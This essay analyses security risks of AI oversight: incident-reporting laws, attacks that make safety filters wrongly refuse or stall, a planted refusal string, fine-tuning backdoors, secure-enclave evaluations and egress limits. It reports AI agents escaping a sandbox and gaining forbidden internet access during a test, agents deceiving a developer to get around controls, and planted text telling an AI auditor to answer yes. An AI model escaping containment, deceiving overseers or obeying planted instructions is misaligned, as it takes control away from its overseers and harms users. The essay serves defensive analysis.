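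Reports under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act go first to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident response team, which normally shares them with its counterparts wherever the product is sold. In 2023, about 50 security experts signed a letter objecting to an earlier draft of the Act. They warned that dozens of agencies would have a live database of unrepaired flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Could be Exploited for Surveillance, Experts Warn*. The digital rights group EFF, which also signed, feared that governments would add the flaws to their own hacking tools. The letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition letter urging reconsideration of the vulnerability disclosure requirements*, proposed that companies report a flaw only after a remedy was available.

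Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but added exceptions. A national team can delay sharing a report if spreading it more widely would create a security risk, and the European Commission adopted more detailed rules for these delays in December 2025. In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the attack.

These exceptions address part of the objection. At least one attacker already knows about any flaw covered by the rule, so the added danger comes from other attackers and from governments that receive the report. Delaying circulation reduces the number of places from which the report could leak. But sharing remains the default, and the first national team can still read about an unrepaired flaw. The duty is less than three months old, so there is too little evidence to settle the argument.

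### What AI developers must report

Three laws set the main reporting duties for developers of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act has applied to such models since August 2025, and its code of practice adds specific deadlines for companies that sign it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law more closely, is due to take effect in January 2027.

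| Law | What developers must report | How fast | To whom | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | "Without undue delay"; under the code, a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect trade secrets, secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it |
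| California SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent warnings go to an appropriate authority, such as the police | Reports are exempt from public records requests |
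| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that would endanger computer systems |

A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days.

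The definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53 leaves out many incidents that would interest an attacker. The theft of a model's weights isn't reportable if nobody gets hurt. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the break-in at Hugging Face fell far below that threshold. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

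This high threshold limits what an attacker could learn by stealing California's incident files, but the state may also never hear about a serious security failure. A developer following the EU code would report stolen weights within five days, possibly before it knew how the thief got in. The AI Office could use that report to warn other developers, but it would have to guard the report carefully because the same information could help attackers.

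California also requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally, even when nothing has gone wrong. A collection of these summaries could be more useful to a spy than a few incident reports, since it may describe dangers in models that nobody outside the companies has seen.

Exempting reports from public records requests keeps them from journalists and competitors, but it doesn't stop hackers. The bank information that hackers accessed at the OCC was legally confidential too. After "strongly" considering the risks to security and trade secrets, California's office may also forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, each of which then has its own copy to protect.

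### The costs of delayed, partial and aggregated reports

Waiting for a repair before reporting a weakness does little harm if the repair takes nine days. California's ordinary 15-day deadline would often allow enough time for such a repair, while New York's 72-hour deadline usually wouldn't. But some weaknesses in AI models have no quick repair. Anthropic, for example, is still strengthening its defences against customers who extract Claude's hidden reasoning. A rule that let companies stay silent until they solved such a problem could keep the public uninformed for years.

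Early reports also matter when the first sign of trouble is minor. An OpenAI team noticed agents' forbidden internet access in late May 2026, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If a law had required OpenAI to report that access within 15 days, a regulator would have known by mid-June and could have asked why the tests continued. None of the three AI laws clearly requires a report at that stage, because no serious harm had occurred.

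A partial report could have alerted a regulator without much risk. The regulator needed to know that agents had escaped their sandbox and that the developer hadn't yet regained control, but it didn't need the agents' exact method. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires a short warning first and the fullest account after a remedy exists. The drawback is that the regulator initially has to trust the company's summary. A company that underestimates a problem, as the OCC did in February 2025, will write a summary that is too reassuring.

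Aggregated reports reveal the least detail. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Readers can use such a report to see whether incidents are becoming more common, although the office also accepts reports from the public and will have to filter out false ones.

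Few companies build frontier models, so combining their incidents may not hide much from a well-informed reader. If the office responds by giving less detail, customers won't be able to tell whether the model they use was involved. A yearly total also comes too late for a company in Hugging Face's position, which would need a private warning naming the systems at risk while there was still time to protect them.

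## Whether oversight can be used to block or alter a system

Some attackers want to stop a system from working (denial of service) or change how it behaves (manipulation), rather than steal reports or copy models. Oversight tools can help them because these tools can refuse a request, retrain a model or, in some proposals, switch off a chip.

### Filters that reject honest requests

Many AI services have a safety filter, often a second language model, that reads each request and blocks it if it looks dangerous. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied how attackers can make these filters block harmless requests, whereas most research looks at how attackers get harmful requests past them. In their scenario, a user's software adds standard instructions to each question before sending it to the model. An attacker who tampers with those instructions can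 make the filter mistake ordinary questions for dangerous ones.

The tests used Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta publishes openly, and two OpenAI models that refuse dangerous requests themselves. The ranges cover several versions of the attack.

| Filter or model | What the attacker could see | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | The filter's internals | 84–99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Its answers only | 51–87% |
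| GPT-3.5 | Its answers only | 16–53% |
| GPT-4o | Its answers only | 12–16% |

Attackers who could see the internals of Llama Guard 3 raised its rejection rate for harmless requests by about 18 percentage points on average. Under AL3 access, evaluators could inspect a developer's filters directly, so a thief who stole an evaluator's notes on a filter might find it easier to make that filter reject harmless requests. But the thief would still have to get into users' software, and an attack built for one filter may fail on another. For example, the attack developed on Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o reject only 0.7% of harmless requests.

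The two defences that Zhang and colleagues tried reduced false rejections, but with either in place, the filters caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and still rejected more than 10% of harmless ones when nobody was attacking. The more practical advice is to protect the user's software in the ordinary ways and to check it by hand if rejections suddenly rise.

Filters now also check AI agents' actions, and an agent often has to wait for a verdict before each one. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) slowed such filters, rather than causing wrong verdicts, by planting text in material the agents read. In the worst case, a check took 148 times as long as usual, or more than 12 minutes. When several agents shared one filter, an attack on one agent made the others wait about two minutes.

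Anyone who adds a time limit as a remedy must also decide what happens when the time runs out. Zhou and colleagues gave an agent ten online shopping tasks, of which it normally completed five. They attacked its safety filter and gave the filter 30 seconds to approve each action. When they blocked unapproved actions, the agent was stopped from taking 34 of its 55 actions and completed three tasks. When they let unapproved actions go ahead, it completed six tasks but paid for a purchase without any safety review. Ten tasks are too few to show whether the attack helped the agent shop, but the unreviewed payment is a serious failure.

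Neither of the other two defences solved the problem. A tool that screens for planted instructions missed the text, and more capable filter models sometimes reasoned for even longer. Zhang and colleagues had found that models with stronger reasoning were harder to fool, but later results are mixed. In one comparison, the attack slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of about 28 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of only about 7. A business could limit the damage by blocking unreviewed payments and letting the agent continue with safer actions, such as reading a page, but an attacker could still stop the payments.

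### Refusals triggered in practice

All of these results come from experiments, but attackers have also made AI systems refuse in the real world. One method used a test phrase that made Claude refuse. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, provided the phrase so that developers could check how their software handled refusals.

Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the phrase also worked when it appeared in a document or a message from somebody else. If the software kept the phrase in the conversation's history, every later request failed too. A user could also include the phrase to stop an automated compliance check of their own session. Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026.

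Before the fix, somebody put the phrase on a Wikipedia discussion page that a scheduled Claude agent read. According to *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a first-hand account, the agent's session ended without an error message every time it fetched the page. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The first clue was a series of usage-policy violations in the logs, so the monitoring records helped solve a problem that a testing feature had caused.

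Other attackers have targeted security tools. ESET's *GuardBreaker* reports that a Russia-aligned group planted text in malware used against a target in Ukraine to try to make AI scanners refuse to inspect the rest of the file. A security team can handle this more easily than a shopping agent can, because it can treat a refusal as suspicious and hold only that file for a person to examine.

### Floods of worthless reports

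Reports can also overwhelm the people who review them. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and software library for transferring data. Fake and AI-generated reports were swamping its small security team, so at the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying people who reported security flaws, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

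In the talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, says that fewer than one in twenty reports of flaws in curl was valid. Chatbots had invented flaws and functions that curl doesn't contain. If each report takes two hours to check, a team spends 40 hours for every real flaw it finds when one report in twenty is valid, compared with eight hours when one in four is.

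Rejecting every report written with AI would also throw away good ones. Stenberg knows of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* mentions that Google has had a similar problem and paused its own bounty for open-source software.

curl's developers blame the financial incentive, and nothing suggests that the senders wanted to stop the project's security work. Removing the reward was therefore a sensible response. It would do little to deter someone who wanted to bury a genuine warning, and AI tools make that kind of sabotage cheap.

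The AI oversight channels most exposed to a flood of submissions are those open to the public, such as the one California's Office of Emergency Services runs for reports of critical safety incidents. Legally required reports come from a few known developers, so an office can protect them by keeping them in a separate queue, but this doesn't protect a warning from an unknown researcher. Leaks of genuine reports can help attackers, while a flood can keep a genuine report from reaching anyone who would act on it.

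### Location checks and kill switches in chips

Some American lawmakers want to build oversight into the chips that run AI. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips to China, and smugglers try to evade the restrictions. A location check would help the authorities find out whether a chip had left its approved destination, and a disabling mechanism would let someone turn it off remotely.

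One kind of location check uses a ping, a signal that the chip has to answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in a known place gets a genuine answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is but not closer, so the check gives only a maximum distance.

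Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected remote disabling in an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* summarises Nvidia's argument that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw in the hardware and that software under the user's control was a better approach.

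Nvidia's processors are also in CT scanners and the systems that track air traffic, so an attacker who gained control of a universal switch could do enormous damage. Abelson and colleagues raised the same objection to giving the police keys that open everything. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but that doesn't weaken the security argument.

The argument applies much less to location checks, since supporters can reply that finding a chip doesn't require the power to turn it off. A proposal that Nvidia responded to in 2025 did include "boot restrictions", which could stop a chip from starting. But the main bill, the Chip Security Act, centres on verification. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which calls for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip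 has been illegally diverted. The quoted passages do not mention disabling chips.

The bill doesn't necessarily require pings either, because the Commerce Department could choose on-site inspections instead. The department would have up to a year after the law took effect to impose a requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, which might give smugglers time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

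A location check that works by pinging chips could be used for denial of service if a missed ping had automatic consequences. For example, if a chip's maker withdrew software support from any chip that stopped responding, an attacker could disrupt a compliant data centre by blocking the responses, without touching the chips. If a missed ping led only to an inspection, the attacker would mostly waste the inspectors' time.

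The industry disagrees about whether the checks would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could build them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Even if Nvidia can build the checks, an attacker might still be able to fake the answers.

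In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills Congress was considering adding to its annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, but the final text was not yet public. Anything in that text is very likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

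### Permission to read and permission to change

Someone who can only read a model's internals may steal its secrets but can't change the model customers use, whereas someone with write access may affect every customer. Hurel and colleagues rate write access as the riskiest kind and include in it changes to activations, weights and safety controls. These changes differ greatly in how long they last.

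| What someone does | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the model or plants instructions in something it reads | Nothing in the model | Until the session ends, although planted text can affect later sessions |
| Edits activations during a test | The model's processing of that input | Until the test run ends |
| Fine-tunes a separate copy | The copy's weights | Until someone deletes the copy |
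| Fine-tunes the model customers use | The weights behind every customer's answers | Until the developer notices and restores an earlier version |
| Changes the live safety controls | What the service blocks for everyone | Until the developer notices and restores the settings |

Editing activations doesn't require permission to make lasting changes to a system, so a developer can let an evaluator do the first without allowing the second. This separation also benefits honest evaluators, because an experiment can have unintended effects.

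Reading a system isn't fully separate from changing it. Hurel and colleagues point out that someone who knows how a developer trains its models can plant harmful training data more precisely. Someone who controls the servers can alter a model's answers without changing its weights. Read access can also lead to manipulation later, though the attacker needs another way in.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning could cause denial of service. They trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service with no more than 20 examples, after which it refused 57% of harmless requests. A version trained to respond to a secret cue refused 78% when the cue was present. The corresponding rates for GPT-4o were much lower, at 2% and 13%. The researchers altered only their own versions of the models, so other customers never received them.

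Criminals have used fine-tuning. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, was an open model whose creator claimed to have trained it further on data about malware. It is the main real-world case of manipulation that Hurel and colleagues describe, but its creator could download the original model freely and didn't need an evaluator's access. None of their examples involves an evaluator planting a backdoor in a model that customers were using. Such an attack remains plausible but undocumented, partly because few evaluators have had the access to try it.

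An attacker can also change the result of an evaluation without changing the model, because the text being graded can mislead an automated grader. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, found that the most effective text hidden in real malware swayed AI reviewers in about 35% of test runs.

### Containing the changes

If evaluators fine-tune only an isolated copy of the model, as Hurel and colleagues recommend, the developer can also confirm that the live model's weights have not changed by comparing digital fingerprints of them from before and after the test.

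This arrangement depends on the sandbox containing the copy, and OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during ExploitGym. A copy that an evaluator has trained to be dangerous needs at least as much isolation as those agents, and it usually needs internet access less than an agent in a hacking test does.

Deleting the altered copy afterwards is better than trying to repair it. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later safety training, so a developer that retrained an altered copy and released it could pass a backdoor on to customers. The developer should also keep the evaluator's harmful examples, and anything the altered copy wrote, out of the training data for future models, because training on them could reproduce the changes in those models even after the copy is deleted.

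A developer can more easily trust that an altered copy of its model has been deleted if the copy never left its servers. If the evaluator holds the weights, the developer has to take the evaluator's word that no other copy exists. But deletion can destroy evidence if the two sides later disagree about what the test found. They can avoid this by saving the training examples, the settings and the identity of the original version, which would let someone rebuild the altered copy. These records need tight security, because a thief who also had the original weights could use them to rebuild it too.

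## Whether secure enclaves protect both sides

Keeping a model on the developer's servers protects the weights, but the evaluator still has to trust the developer not to read the test questions. The main technical proposal for protecting both is the secure enclave, whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The developer can load its weights into an enclave and the evaluator can load its questions, without either having to reveal its data to the other.

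Evaluators have reason to worry that their test questions will leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. Even accidental leaks inflate a model's score, and larger models benefit more.

### How an enclave test works

The operator of an ordinary server can copy its memory, or run one program while claiming to run another. Enclave hardware is meant to prevent both. Intel or AMD burns secret numbers into each suitable chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory.

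An outsider can't tell from encryption what software is running inside the enclave, so the machine computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a digital fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip then signs the full set of hashes to produce a statement called an attestation.

A test that uses OpenMined's PySyft software has six main steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them rents a machine and starts an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
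2. Each side requests an attestation and compares the fingerprints with those of software it trusts. The request includes a number chosen for the occasion, so nobody can answer with an old attestation.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the questions to work with.
4. Over encrypted connections, the developer sends in the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator sends in the questions and the scoring code.
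5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever side the two agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

The fifth step is awkward because the code may be secret too. A developer's code can reveal how its model is built, and an evaluator's code can reveal how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if software can confirm that those parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list might include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, but none that sends data over a network.

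The reviewer then knows that the hidden code can't send the test questions anywhere, but can't be sure that its answers are genuine. Even code that only does arithmetic could detect a test question and change the answer.

### Whom each side still has to trust

Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a threat model for enclaves that run AI models. The paper covers serving models to customers and excludes interpretability research, but audits would use the same hardware. In this threat model, the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Each party also treats the others as potential attackers.

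The paper adopts an industry definition under which an enclave only has to make attacking a running program not worthwhile, a weaker goal than perfect secrecy. Using an enclave still requires several kinds of trust.

| Who needs to be trustworthy | What they could do wrong | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The chip makers | Lose the keys behind their certificates, or ship faulty firmware that outsiders can't inspect | Both sides |
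| The company that runs the data centre | Collude with a chip maker or tamper with the machine | Whichever side doesn't control the data centre |
| Whoever compiles the enclave's software | Add something that isn't in the published source code | Everyone else |
| Whoever checks the attestation | Accept a false one | Anyone who relies on that check |
| The evaluator | Misuse the model's answers | The developer |

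Reproducible builds largely solve the problem of trusting whoever compiles the code. Everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, so one honest person whose file differs from the distributed one can expose a substitution. Outsiders can't check firmware this way because the chip makers keep its source code secret.

Encryption keys are another weak point. The weights stay encrypted until a key service checks the enclave's attestation and releases the key. A thief who took over the developer's cloud administrator account could change the service's rules and decrypt the weights without breaking into the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when an enclave needs the key, which suits an evaluation that lasts a few days. For the models most worth stealing, RAND's report on securing weights calls for a key that the enclave itself creates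 and never releases.

Developers also have to revoke a retired enclave's access to the key. Otherwise an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw and exploit that flaw to get the weights.

### Three trials

| Trial | Model | What the evaluator brought | Hardware | Was the model secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and UK AISI, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of a public biology dataset | NVIDIA H100 with an AMD processor, in Microsoft's cloud | No |
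| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, June 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Tools for reading activations | Eight NVIDIA H200s | No |
| Google DeepMind with AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Unreleased safety prompts | One NVIDIA H100 with an Intel processor, in Google's cloud | Yes |

The 2024 trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation at all. With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. The trial was not designed to hide the model's architecture.

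The Gemini trial was the first in which both sides had something real to protect. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

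The trial had important gaps. Google's engineers couldn't rewrite all of Gemini's code with open-source functions in the time available, so AVERI had to accept code it couldn't inspect or check against the agreed list. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Nobody outside Google could fully reproduce the enclave's operating system builds, although the source code is public.

AVERI was therefore trusting Google as the model's owner, the data centre's operator and the checker of the attestation. The trial is good evidence that a large company will put a proprietary model through such a process, but much weaker evidence that a determined Google could not have read the prompts. The set-up protects well against accidental leaks, which may be the more common problem.

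Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and promises not to log prompts "have long kept external test prompts confidential", and Google doesn't claim that these older methods had failed.

The technical report does not include a price or Gemini's scores, and all its authors belong to organisations that took part. Its figure for the extra computing, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post, not from the trial. It describes legal agreements and code review as a bigger obstacle than computing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought such methods needed "significant efficiency improvements" before they could work for frontier models.

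Both views may be right, because Flash-Lite ran on a single GPU (the chip that does most of an AI model's arithmetic), while the largest models need many. Spreading a model over a cluster creates new leaks, since the timing of messages between GPUs may reveal something about how the model is built. The choice of hardware can also leak information, as anyone who reads that Flash-Lite ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory learns roughly how large its weights can be.

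### Reading activations inside an enclave

The Gemini trial used the model only to answer prompts. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, wanted to see whether evaluators could also study a model's internals inside an enclave, and it ran its test on Tinfoil's enclave service. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the result in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, on Tinfoil's blog. The test used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters and public weights. A tool from UK AISI copied the model's activations as each layer ran.

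Pour Demain's proposed system would also let an evaluator alter activations, see which specialised parts of the model handle each token, and calculate gradients for the inputs. Tinfoil calls this grey-box access, though Charnock and colleagues classify access to activations and gradients as AL3.

Reading activations slowed the model considerably. A GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions so that it doesn't have to wait for the main processor before every operation. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so it has to turn replay off. The main processor then sends each instruction separately, and the enclave adds a delay by encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU. The post gives full timings for one set of runs and percentages for GLM-5.1.

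| How the model ran | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Shortcut off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Shortcut off, tool attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Turning the shortcut off made the model about 3.5 times slower even outside the enclave. The enclave then added 38%. An evaluator who accepts the slowdown from reading activations therefore has little reason to object to the enclave's additional slowdown. A better-designed tool could also keep the shortcut for layers that nobody is studying. Tinfoil sells enclave hosting, so it has an interest in these figures looking good. The figures also don't show whether a company would let outsiders read the activations of a secret model.

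### Attacks on the chips

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that extract secrets from enclaves using a device fitted between a server's memory and its circuit board. In May 2026, another group published an attack that needs only software.

| Attack | Enclave technology affected | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on servers | A device inside the machine |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | A device inside the machine |
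| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A device inside the machine |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | Software only |

TEE.fail is the most relevant of these attacks to the Gemini trial, which used Intel TDX. It can extract a key that Intel's attestation depends on. An attacker with that key could presumably make a fake enclave look genuine, and an evaluator would then send its questions to the attacker even after checking the attestation carefully.

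Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks like TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks largely to the way current chips encrypt memory, which the makers can fix only by changing the hardware. It also points out that guarded data centres are harder to attack, because someone has to install a device there.

A data centre's physical security protects an enclave only against attackers who don't control the site. Google's data centre probably protects Gemini's weights well against thieves, but an evaluator worried about Google itself can't rely on that protection. If the evaluator hosted the machine, the developer would have the same problem. A data centre owned by neither side would be better for both, provided they could tell where the enclave was running. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to check this.

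*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract the root secret from which an EPYC Milan processor derives its signing key. Trask and colleagues rely on that key to stop a machine from misreporting its firmware version. With the root secret, a dishonest operator could probably make an outdated, vulnerable machine appear fully updated without opening the case. An evaluator can refuse to use Milan processors, but would know to do so only after someone had published the flaw.

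AMD has introduced defences against some of the earlier attacks on its memory systems. But judging by the record so far, anyone who sends secrets into an enclave should expect researchers to find more flaws.

Many weaknesses in secure enclaves come from outside the chip. WhatsApp uses enclaves to summarise messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an independent review found 28 problems in that system, eight of them severe enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy guarantees. A small evaluator that sets up an enclave for one test may have neither Meta's money for a thorough review nor its millions of users to justify one. Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to try to forge attestations before anyone relies on them.

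Despite these flaws, enclaves make deliberate snooping much harder. A developer may be able to read questions an evaluator sends through an ordinary interface just by opening a log, but reading them in an enclave takes a specialised attack, which the developer couldn't plausibly call an accident if caught. This protection is enough for most benchmark questions, but less convincing for a secret that a foreign intelligence service would spend years trying to obtain.

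### Cryptographic proofs of an audit

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust chip makers. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. A developer would first publish a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer could then prove that each answer in a test came from those weights.

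Such proofs would help expose the swapped answers that auditors in Goyal and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect. They don't hide the evaluator's questions, though, because the developer runs the model and has to see its inputs. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data that stays encrypted, could hide the questions, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it wasn't mature enough for models of this size.

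Proofs are also slow to produce. In 2024, the research system zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A modern GPU can run the same pass in less than a second, so the proof took very roughly a thousand times as long, while the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by a third at most. At 15 minutes each, proving 10,000 answers one after another would take 104 days, and it would take longer for frontier models, which are much larger.

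An auditor could ask for proofs of only a random sample of the answers. Suppose the developer has to commit to all 10,000 answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check. If it has falsified 10% of them, checking 50 would take half a day and would catch at least one false answer 99.5% of the time. If it had falsified only one answer, the same check would have a 0.5% chance of finding it.

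Brundage and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs promising for evaluations and for showing how a company has used its computing power. The second use might help rule out secret training runs. Of these methods, only enclaves are currently fast enough to run a whole evaluation of a large model.

### Limits on what can leave

In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security, it introduced limits on how much data could leave its protected systems, which it described as preliminary. The limits are meant to make the size of the weights a defence, because a thief who has broken in still has to get an enormous file out, and unusual traffic may reveal the theft before it finishes.

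If the weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and outbound data is capped at one gigabyte a day, copying out the whole file would take about 1,000 days. By then, the developer would probably have found the thief or replaced the model. But this estimate holds only if the thief needs the full file, one cap covers every route out, and the thief doesn't already have an encrypted copy.

| What the thief can do | Time needed |
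|---|---|
| Send the full file under one cap | 1,000 days |
| Shrink the file to a quarter of its size | 250 days |
| Use ten machines that each have their own cap | 100 days |
| Shrink the file and use ten machines | 25 days |
| Take only the key to an encrypted copy stolen earlier | Less than a second |

Shrinking the file usually makes the stolen model somewhat worse, but a thief may accept that. A cap on total egress across all machines works much better than a separate cap for each. The last row is the most serious exception, because developers may keep encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage. Developers who rely on an egress limit therefore also need to protect the keys and the encrypted files carefully.

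A cap of one gigabyte a day would be hard to apply to a popular chatbot, whose replies add up to far more than that, but it suits many evaluations. If each reply is about 2,500 characters long, a gigabyte holds 400,000 replies. Activations are much bulkier. A model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, produces about 1.3 megabytes of them per token if each number takes up two bytes. The evaluator would reach the cap after about 760 tokens, little more than a page of text.

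The practical solution is to analyse activations inside the enclave and release only the conclusions. This also makes it harder for hidden scoring code to leak weights disguised as results.

### Which audits suit an enclave

Enclaves work best when the evaluator knows in advance what to ask. The clearest case is a private benchmark, especially one repeated after every update, since the two sides can then reuse most of the code they have already approved. An enclave could also compare fingerprints of the weights to confirm that customers are getting the version that passed the test. Some work on internals is suitable too. For example, an auditor could run a finished classifier on a model's activations and take away only the classifier's accuracy.

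Exploration is harder, because researchers change their analysis whenever they see something odd. If every new version needed another 28 minutes of joint approval, 40 versions would take almost 19 hours. The real figure would probably be higher, since the 2024 trial involved a public model and staff who were all waiting on the call. Evaluators could avoid some of this delay by getting approval once for a tool that accepts any prompt. They could then follow up surprising answers freely, but would still need permission for a new kind of analysis.

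Private prompts also prevent the developer from reviewing queries for signs of copying or misuse. In the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff read the model's full responses. Agreeing beforehand on a maximum number of prompts would limit copying, but a few prompts might be enough to plan a cyberattack.

Enclaves are even less suited to tests of hacking skill, because the weights or the questions could leak through any connection to a tool, a target or the internet. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help by stopping immediately if a model tampered with its harness or sandbox, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But the machine takes these fingerprints as the software loads, so catching later changes would require additional checks.

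An AI auditor might allow some exploration without showing a person the secrets. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI model working with an enclave examines a company's private code and gives an outside human auditor only yes-or-no answers. The AI can follow leads in code that the human auditor can't see, but the human auditor still has to think of the right question. The company could also plant text in the code that tells the AI to answer yes. The signed transcript would contain that text, but someone with permission to read the transcript would have to notice it.

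## Whether placing evaluators inside companies reduces exposure

An enclave works best for questions that an evaluator can write down in advance. For more open-ended work, AI companies have begun to bring outsiders into their offices as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research wants evaluators embedded because many problems arise long before a model is finished. Embedding also changes who could leak or steal a company's secrets.

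When evaluators work inside a company, the files can stay in the building. An evaluator who uses only the company's machines doesn't need a key on a private server, like the key an attacker stole from METR, or a copy of the transcripts in a database elsewhere. But more people can then see what employees see. They can remember it, and a spy can bribe, threaten or trick them as easily as anyone else.

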